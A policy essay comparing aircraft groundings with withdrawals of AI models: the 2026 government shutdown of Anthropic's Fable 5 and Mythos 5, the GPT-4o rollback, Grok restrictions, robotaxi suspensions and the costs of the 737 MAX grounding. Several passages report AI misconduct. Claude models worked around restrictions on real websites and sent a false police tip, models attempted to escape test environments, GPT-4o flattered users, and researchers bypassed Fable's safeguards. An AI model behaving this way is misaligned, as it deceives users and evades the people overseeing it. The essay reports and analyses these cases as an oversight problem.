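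American law gives regulators more power when the AI drives a car. Under federal vehicle law a recall can cover software, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because of problems with its Autosteer feature. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. California's power over driverless taxis is closer to a grounding. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Both powers exist because the software is in a vehicle, so neither would apply to the same kind of model in a chatbot.

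The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than a grounding by ordering companies to delete models, but only because they had obtained or used training data unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, warns that this can be grossly disproportionate, since a company may have to delete an entire model over a small amount of unlawful data, whether or not that data contributed to any harm. No statute specifically addresses the remedy. Deletion is also a poor response to a safety flaw, because engineers may need the weights to find out what went wrong.

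Government agencies can at least stop using a model. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argues that existing guidance and procurement rules already let agencies suspend a system pending a safety review. A suspension would protect the agencies' own work, but all other customers could still use the model.

**Other countries.** On paper, some countries have broader powers over running systems. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a system to be suspended or recalled after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. China's regulators can order a generative AI service to suspend operation if its provider refuses to correct violations, but those rules mostly concern illegal content. Of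 the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and Article 93 is the only binding provision that applies to a general-purpose model itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act would come closest to giving an American official the FAA's power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to restrict or shut down a model, and the developer would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The order would stay in force while the developer asked for reconsideration, and disobeying it could cost $20 million a day. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

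A lack of legal authority has mattered in practice. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The legal share is partly a product of the classification, because Perez counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps even where reliable technical screening did not exist. For autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, so new legal powers alone would not be enough.

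### What evidence should permit a return

The developer of a hosted model can easily make sure that every copy has the remedy by replacing the version on its own servers and checking which one is running, but it is harder to show that the remedy works.

Investigators may not need to explain a failure completely before a grounded model returns to service. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and it let the aircraft fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez notes that the return did not depend on a finished accident investigation. Boeing's changes included a steel enclosure to contain a battery fire, whatever had started it. An AI developer could similarly remove the tool that made a failure dangerous, even if nobody understood why the model had misused it.

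If the developer repairs the model instead, the rule of three gives a minimum amount of testing. To be 95 percent confident that the repaired model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the requests that used to cause trouble, engineers need to run about 30,000 varied requests of that kind without a failure, which they could do within hours. But how reliable the result is depends on how closely the test requests resemble what people actually send, and the engineers also have to check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

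Someone then has to judge the results. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has withdrawn a model must add safeguards and repeat its risk assessment, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues propose that outside experts might certify a repair, or that a model might stay offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Perez found no AI law in force that specifies who may authorise a return or on what evidence.

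Independent review may become more important as AI does more of the safety work. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates AI systems that do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to obscure evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

### Where the comparison with aircraft is weakest

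A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that developers who publish their weights, or whose weights leak, cannot in effect decommission the systems that others build with those weights. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal.

A partial answer is to stop the main websites and cloud companies from distributing or running the model. The EU's highest court took a similar approach when it required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, although the original pages stayed online. Perez found no AI instrument directed at the sites that distribute models. Such a rule would work better for some flaws than for others. Most people would replace a model that gives wrong drug doses, but someone who wants a model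 without safeguards will keep the old file. For that kind of danger, the decision whether to publish the weights matters most.

Another difficulty is that the fallback model may have the same flaw or too little capacity. Suppose one developer handles 40 percent of all requests, and its competitors handle the other 60 percent but could handle up to 75. If the first developer's model goes offline, 25 percent of all requests will go unanswered. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, which could include human operators as well as less capable systems, and giving safety-critical customers priority. A developer that kept an earlier version ready for hospitals and emergency services would have less reason to hesitate before withdrawing the current one, provided it had checked the earlier version for the same flaw.

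Critics can also object that "unsafe" is too vague for an AI model. Aviation's definitions are clearer, but the FAA still had to ground the 737 MAX and the MD-11 without a proven cause. It could do so because a crash is plainly unacceptable and everyone knows when one has happened. Some AI failures are equally clear, such as an agent attacking a hospital's computers, and a grounding power could begin with those. The power would be much harder to apply to a model that gives slightly worse advice than its predecessor.

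The strongest argument against grounding AI models is that developers can often repair them on their own servers while people keep using them, as Tesla did with its cars. But the A320 also had a quick repair, and each affected aircraft still had to stay on the ground until it had the approved protection. A quick repair shortens a grounding, but copies left in use can keep failing until the repair arrives.

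Whether to stop in the meantime depends on what the failures cost. Suppose N copies each fail at a rate r, each failure does harm h, going without the model costs c per hour, and switching users over and back costs a fixed amount S. If the failures do more harm per hour than the stoppage, stopping is worthwhile when the repair will take longer than

S ÷ (Nrh − c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw causes ten failures an hour, each doing $50,000 of harm, and that a stoppage costs $300,000 an hour plus a one-time switching cost of $1 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the repair will take more than five hours. If each failure does $5 million of harm, stopping is worthwhile for any repair longer than about 72 seconds. Because an airliner's failure does so much more harm than a chatbot's, a quick repair can justify leaving the chatbot online but not letting the airliner take off.

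The calculation also requires a realistic estimate of the repair time, and the early estimates for the MCAS fix were far too short.

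## How close have AI withdrawals come to a grounding?

On 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days and stayed off for 19 days.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June, and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and it had not objected. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside firms had also spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

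On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told senior officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

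The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. It did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government apparently wanted this result. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that night to say the models would have to come down, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

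### A licence requirement as an off-switch

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to cut off access to an AI model.

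Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied equally to Canadians, so the second ground is an odd basis for it.

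It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But people who use Fable receive only answers to their prompts, not the model's weights. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

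The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy the technology this way, giving access may amount to releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

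Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible. Answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. Even then, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Fable's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

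An airworthiness directive names the unsafe condition and the work that will correct it, but Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the government's concern. In a letter six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

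### What the two sides disagreed about

The government's concern began with the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards prevented Fable's users from using those abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

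Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to the model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access, which might let China copy the model by distillation. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

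Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process that same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard for recalls to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

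Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the evidence. Many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

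The two sides were partly arguing about different flaws. If the flaw was the bypass and what it produced, many models shared it and the order stopped too few of them. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. On that view, the flaw was a weak safeguard on an unusually dangerous ability, and Fable was the only public model with that combination. The results so far could be harmless and still be a warning, as Concorde's earlier tyre bursts were.

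Anthropic replied that the technique had not come close to unlocking the dangerous abilities. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. This is a good answer about that technique but less reassuring about future ones, because Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably eventually find a universal bypass that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. The technique had caused no known harm when officials acted, so their case depended on a small chance of something very serious.

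Neither definition of the flaw fully explains why the order covered both models. Anthropic had designed Mythos 5 to run with fewer safeguards, so a gap in Fable's safeguards was not a flaw in Mythos. Fear of Chinese copying would explain the order's scope, if officials had good evidence for it.

Earlier conflict between the government and Anthropic made the order harder to trust. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others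 thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention. It is unclear how much of that testing came before the letter, which went out about a day after Amazon's first call.

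Acting quickly can be justified. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied for months on an untested assumption about pilots, and 157 more people died. A government that acts on a warning before anyone is hurt avoids that mistake but will act on false alarms more often, so it matters a great deal how quickly someone can check the alarm and reverse the decision.

### How the models came back

Tom's Hardware reports that the day after the order, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. It was less clear how complete the fix had to be. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes one possible condition, that nobody could bypass the models' safeguards at all, and notes that this may be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough instead, so that "everyone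 feels safe, secure and happy", but engineers cannot test for that.

Italy's data protection authority had been clearer about its conditions in 2023, when its privacy order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published a list of required changes within two weeks, and the service returned about a month after the order. The changes mostly concerned notices, users' rights and age checks, which are easier to specify than resistance to attack.

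Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington and trained a new safeguard classifier to recognise the technique. According to a US official, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts could both be true if the safeguards were very strong overall but still had a gap that officials wanted closed.

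Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The list controlled who used the model rather than what it would do. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

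The same letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. For two weeks, the order had barred them from using it without a licence, even though some of them may have been among the people best able to fix the problem. Rozenshtein had foreseen this difficulty. The order grounding the 737 MAX avoided it by letting the FAA permit flights without passengers for testing and repair.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

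The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days of Fable's return, users complained of tighter coding restrictions and blocked questions about basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

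Some extra blocking is almost unavoidable when attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 is an attempt at the technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 1 percent of the others. It would then block about 1,000 more harmless requests for every attempt it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attempt could do, and Anthropic's evidence suggests this technique could do very little.

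Anthropic's remedy added a barrier against one known route to the model's abilities but left those abilities in place. This was closer to the steel enclosure around the Boeing 787's battery than to a redesign. Restoring service on that basis can be reasonable, but another bypass could start the same argument again.

Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale would have given officials and the company something more definite to argue about in June. But every company drafting the scale has products that could go offline because of a high score, and the scale doesn't specify who may act on a score.

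*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency for that purpose. The agency could conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and then impose a temporary order, but it would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. Under this scheme, a narrow bypass would call for a patch and monitoring, so Fable would probably have stayed online unless the government could show that the danger was wider. Rasser also notes that CAISI has only about 30 staff, who would find a 72-hour review difficult unless they already knew the model well.

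### Withdrawals that companies chose

Most AI withdrawals have been companies' own decisions. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The following week, OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that it raised concerns about users' mental health.

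The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Like the A320's rollback, this one was quick because a trusted earlier version existed. (OpenAI's eventual retirement of GPT-4o was a separate decision.)

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. Users' approval was a poor safeguard against this flaw, since people tend to like being agreed with.

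In January 2026 the social network X restricted image generation by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. X first let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account there. Several days later it announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures for anyone, including subscribers, to put real people in revealing clothing.

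By then many people had already been harmed, and several governments were involved. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, then lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from the company. X's measures removed only some functions, and journalists found that the separate Grok app could still produce such images. Restricting one product had left the same fault in another, much as an order covering only the MD-11 would have left the related DC-10s flying.

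A company can also restrict models that are still in its laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

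Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It has also built a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Suspending access is cruder, but it does not depend on a classifier detecting every attempt. The suspension applied only to internal evaluations, so customers could keep using Claude online.

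### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis resemble aircraft more closely because their failures can injure people in the street and a regulator licenses them. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

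Any other Cruise car with that software could have done the same. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and found that the company had misrepresented their safety. The suspension had no fixed end date. The department listed the steps Cruise had to complete before applying to have the permits reinstated, and let the company keep testing with a human safety driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations in other states two days later and then recalled the software in 950 cars. It never brought back its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

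Waymo, Cruise's main rival, has usually repaired its software while its cars kept running. In Phoenix in December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted its path. Nobody was hurt. The failure was systematic and had an obvious trigger, but the second crash came too soon for anyone to act on the first. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished in January, so no car still needed the repair when it formally recalled the old software in February 2024.

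In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off, but Waymo declined. Waymo had already updated the software, but the district recorded more violations afterwards. A recall that leaves cars in service relies heavily on the first repair working.

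Waymo did stop its service in San Francisco that month, when a power cut disabled many traffic lights. Its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request for confirmation. This shared trigger led many cars to send requests at once, which overloaded the remote staff, and cars blocked traffic while they waited at junctions. The company paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

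### Which of these were groundings?

The table compares the cases. "Return" means the return of whatever had stopped.

| Case | Flaw or concern | Harm already done? | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What allowed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Bypassed safeguards and possible misuse for cyberattacks | None known | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the stop to all users | Both models, worldwide | 19 days for Fable; 14 for Mythos's first returning users | New classifier, government tests and commitments |
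| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophancy | Bad responses to users; extent unknown | OpenAI | The new version, for all users | Permanently | No return; the earlier version replaced it |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Yes, widespread | X; Indonesia and Malaysia in their territory | Some image functions; all of Grok in the two countries | National blocks: up to about three weeks | Assurances to the two governments |
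| Cruise, October 2023 | Unsafe response after a collision | Yes, a serious injury | California; then Cruise in other states | All driverless operation | Permanently for the taxi service | California set conditions, but the service never returned |
| Waymo recalls, 2024 and 2025 | Errors around a towed truck and school buses | Minor damage; traffic violations | Waymo, under federal recall rules | Nothing; cars stayed in service | Not applicable | Not applicable |
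| Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | Overload during a power cut | Blocked traffic | Waymo | Service in one city | About a day | The easing of the power cut |
| Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal tests | No end date reported | No condition reported |

Cruise's suspension had the most features of a grounding. California's regulator stopped every driverless copy in the state after an accident that suggested a shared flaw, set conditions for their return and still allowed testing. But the state could do this because it licensed the cars. Cruise was also running hundreds of cars, while a popular AI model serves millions of people.

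The GPT-4o rollback also affected every copy, and it addressed a real flaw in the version users were running. No outside authority ordered it or had to approve the replacement, so it most resembles an airline grounding its own aircraft and flying an older type instead. X's restrictions on Grok were more like the speed limits on the Lockheed Electra, although two countries blocked the chatbot entirely. Waymo's recalls were like airworthiness directives that let aircraft keep flying, while its pause in San Francisco was a brief, self-imposed grounding.

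The Fable suspension resembled a grounding most closely in its reach. A government order took every copy of a publicly available model out of use within five hours, and Anthropic had to satisfy government testers before the model came back. But no accident had happened, and the order did not state what Anthropic had to fix. The order also formally restricted foreigners' access rather than the operation of an unsafe product.

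It was also a response to the danger of misuse. The nearest parallel in aviation may be 11 September 2001, when the FAA ordered all civil aircraft in American airspace to land because hijackers were using some of them as weapons. The aircraft had no design flaw to correct, and flights resumed under tighter security. An attacker whose technique no longer works on Fable will try another, a problem Boeing did not face when it changed the 737 MAX's software to handle a faulty sensor.

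## What have fleet groundings cost, and who paid?

The number of aircraft grounded is a poor guide to the cost. The 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing about $21 billion. The A320 order of November 2025 covered far more aircraft, yet Wizz Air, which flies only A320-family jets, reported that it cancelled no flights.

### Boeing's bill for the 737 MAX

In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing's cost estimates totaled $18.6 billion. That was more than double its forecast of three months earlier, according to AVweb's *Boeing*. FlightGlobal breaks the total into $8.3 billion of compensation for customers, $6.3 billion of higher production costs, and $4 billion for halting production and restarting it slowly. Boeing's *2020 Annual Report* later raised the figures for compensation and for the production halt and restart, and listed some smaller expenses. The table combines the latest figures.

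| Cost to Boeing | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines, in cash, discounts and services | 9.3 |
| Higher expected cost of building 737s | 6.3 |
| Halting production and restarting slowly | 5.0 |
| Storage, written-down inventory, pilot training and software updates | 0.7 |
| Total | 21.3 |

Storage, training, software updates and write-downs make up less than 4 percent of the total. Some engineering work probably appears elsewhere in the accounts, but most of the money clearly went on the consequences of waiting for the repair. Insurance seems to have covered about $0.5 billion of the compensation. The pandemic would have slowed production in 2020 even if the MAX had been flying, so it is hard to tell how much of the $5 billion was due to the grounding.

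Headline totals for groundings often include the cost of the crashes. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines harmed by the grounding, and Boeing had already counted it as compensation. The rest was a $243.6 million penalty and $500 million for the families of those who died. Boeing could have owed both even if no regulator had grounded the fleet. Boeing could not estimate what the remaining lawsuits and investigations might cost beyond its insurance.

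Lost sales are harder to measure. Boeing delivered 380 airliners in 2019, down from 806 the year before, according to Boeing (2020), and its revenue fell by $24.6 billion. But much of that revenue was delayed rather than lost, because Boeing still had the aircraft. About 425 were waiting for delivery at the end of 2020.

Some customers did leave. Boeing's order backlog fell by $130 billion between 2018 and 2020, which AirInsight links to the MAX crisis and to customers' ability to cancel orders for delayed aircraft. But only about $27 billion of the fall came in 2019, and the other $100 billion came in 2020, during the pandemic. The grounding probably made the 2020 fall worse, since it let airlines cancel their contracts just when they had stopped needing aircraft.

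None of these figures include Boeing's suppliers, which lost orders when it stopped building the MAX from January to May 2020.

### What airlines lost, and how Boeing compensated them

Southwest Airlines had 34 MAXs grounded and was due to receive another 41 during 2019. It estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income that year by $828 million, more than a fifth of what it would otherwise have earned. Its capacity shrank by 1.6 percent instead of growing by nearly 5 percent as planned (Southwest Airlines, 2020). The airline still had to pay for staff and facilities meant for a larger fleet, so its cost per seat-mile rose. It delayed retiring seven older, less fuel-efficient aircraft and closed its operation at Newark.

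American Airlines had 24 MAXs and expected the grounding to cost it $540 million in 2019. According to Aviation News Online, the airline cancelled 9,475 flights in the third quarter at a cost of about $140 million. That is nearly $15,000 per flight.

Adding these losses to Boeing's $21.3 billion would count some costs twice, because Boeing's compensation covered part of them. Southwest and American received most of their compensation for 2019 as lower aircraft prices rather than cash. Fortune (2020) reports that American would receive the benefit over several years. American planned to share about $30 million with employees, and Southwest added $124 million to its profit-sharing.

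Passengers also paid, and nobody compensated them. Rucinski and Shivdas (2019), in *American Airlines sees $400 million pretax hit in 2019*, reported that US airlines could charge more because seats were scarcer. Southwest attributed about one percentage point of its growth in revenue per seat-mile to its reduced capacity. On revenue of $22.4 billion, that is roughly $220 million, though some of it may reflect fuller aircraft instead of higher fares.

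Taxpayers also paid some of the cost, because companies that lose money pay less tax. Boeing lost $2.3 billion before tax in 2019 and $0.6 billion after tax, although part of the difference came from an unrelated settlement with state tax authorities.

### Cost per aircraft per day

Dividing by aircraft and by day makes groundings easier to compare. The table uses 2019 prices, adjusted by US consumer inflation.

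| Operator and type | What the figure measures | Aircraft and days | Per aircraft per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, 737 MAX, 2019 | Lost operating income | 34 for 294 days | $83,000 |
| American, 737 MAX, 2019 | Lost pre-tax income | 24 for 294 days | $77,000 |
| All Nippon Airways (ANA), 787, January 2013 | Lost revenue | 17 for 15 days | $66,000 |
| FedEx, MD-11, 2025–26 | Total cost, upper estimate | About 30 (assumed) for six months | $26,000 |

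These figures are rough. Southwest's falls to about $38,000 if we count all 75 aircraft it expected to have by the end of 2019, as though the 41 undelivered ones had been due in March. The $15.4 million that FlightGlobal reported for ANA is lost revenue, so it doesn't subtract the fuel and other costs the airline saved by cancelling 459 flights. FedEx's figure is based on the company's estimate of up to $175 million, which AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* cites.

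How much a grounding hurts an airline depends partly on the share of capacity it loses. American's MAXs had made about 1.4 percent of its flights, according to HeraldNet's *$185 million and 7,800 canceled flights*, while the aircraft missing at Southwest would have made up about a tenth of its fleet. Southwest's chief executive called this a "crisis-like challenge" and said the airline was losing market share, FlightGlobal reports.

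Spare capacity reduces the cost of a grounding. ANA flew about a third of the 50 787s in service, more than any other airline, but many of its domestic flights had plenty of empty seats. CAPA's *All Nippon Airways' 787 grounding mitigated by very low domestic load factors* explains that this let ANA rearrange its other aircraft. The 787 fleet was also small. Boeing expected no significant effect on its 2013 financial forecast and planned to keep increasing production, according to IBTimes UK's *Dreamliner Cancellations in January Cause $15 Million Loss for All Nippon Airways*. Boeing made that prediction early in the grounding, and ANA's 787s did not resume scheduled flights until June.

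In 1979, US airlines' 138 DC-10s were grounded for 37 days, or about 5,100 aircraft-days, compared with roughly 238,000 for the MAX. At $80,000 per aircraft per day, the DC-10 grounding would have cost US airlines about $400 million in 2019 prices, or $115 million in 1979 prices. This estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller airliner, so the real figure may well have been higher.

In the A320 case, the disruption to each airline depended mostly on how long its aircraft were grounded. American had reloaded the earlier software on 59 of its 209 affected aircraft within hours and mostly finished the next day, according to FlightGlobal. Wizz Air had to fix 83 aircraft, a third of its fleet. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) describes the disruption in Britain as minimal. The Colombian airline Avianca still had about two dozen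 aircraft on the ground four days after the order, and its parent company called the effects "very significant".

A slower repair could have been ruinous. At $80,000 per aircraft per day, grounding all 6,000 affected A320s would have cost $480 million a day. That rate assumes that airlines can find some replacements, but there would have been far too few spare aircraft, because the grounded planes were over half of the world's A320 family and Airbus and Boeing make most large airliners.

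Even a short grounding can be expensive for the manufacturer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks. Boeing recorded a $443 million charge, after insurance, to compensate airlines for disruption from both the accident and the grounding.

### Was the MAX grounding worth its cost?

Economists compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life, the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $109 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $10.9 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $10.9 million as the value for 2019.

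The FAA's December 2018 analysis predicted about 2,921 deaths over the life of the MAX fleet if nobody fixed the software. If avoiding one death is worth $10.9 million, avoiding all of them would be worth $31.8 billion. The grounding cost Boeing $21.3 billion, or $7.3 million per death avoided, so by this estimate it was worth the cost.

But this credits the grounding with everything the new software achieved. Boeing was already working on a software change, and airlines could have installed it while the fleet kept flying. If that had prevented the same deaths for $1 billion, the cost would have been about $340,000 per death prevented. The early version might have prevented fewer, since it came without the simulator training that regulators eventually required. A fairer test of the grounding itself is how many people would have died if the fleet had kept flying during the 20 months it was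 stopped.

| Deaths credited to the grounding | Number | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| All those predicted without a fix | 2,921 | $7.3 million |
| Those during the 20 months, at the risk an FAA engineer estimated in March 2019 | About 560 | $38 million |
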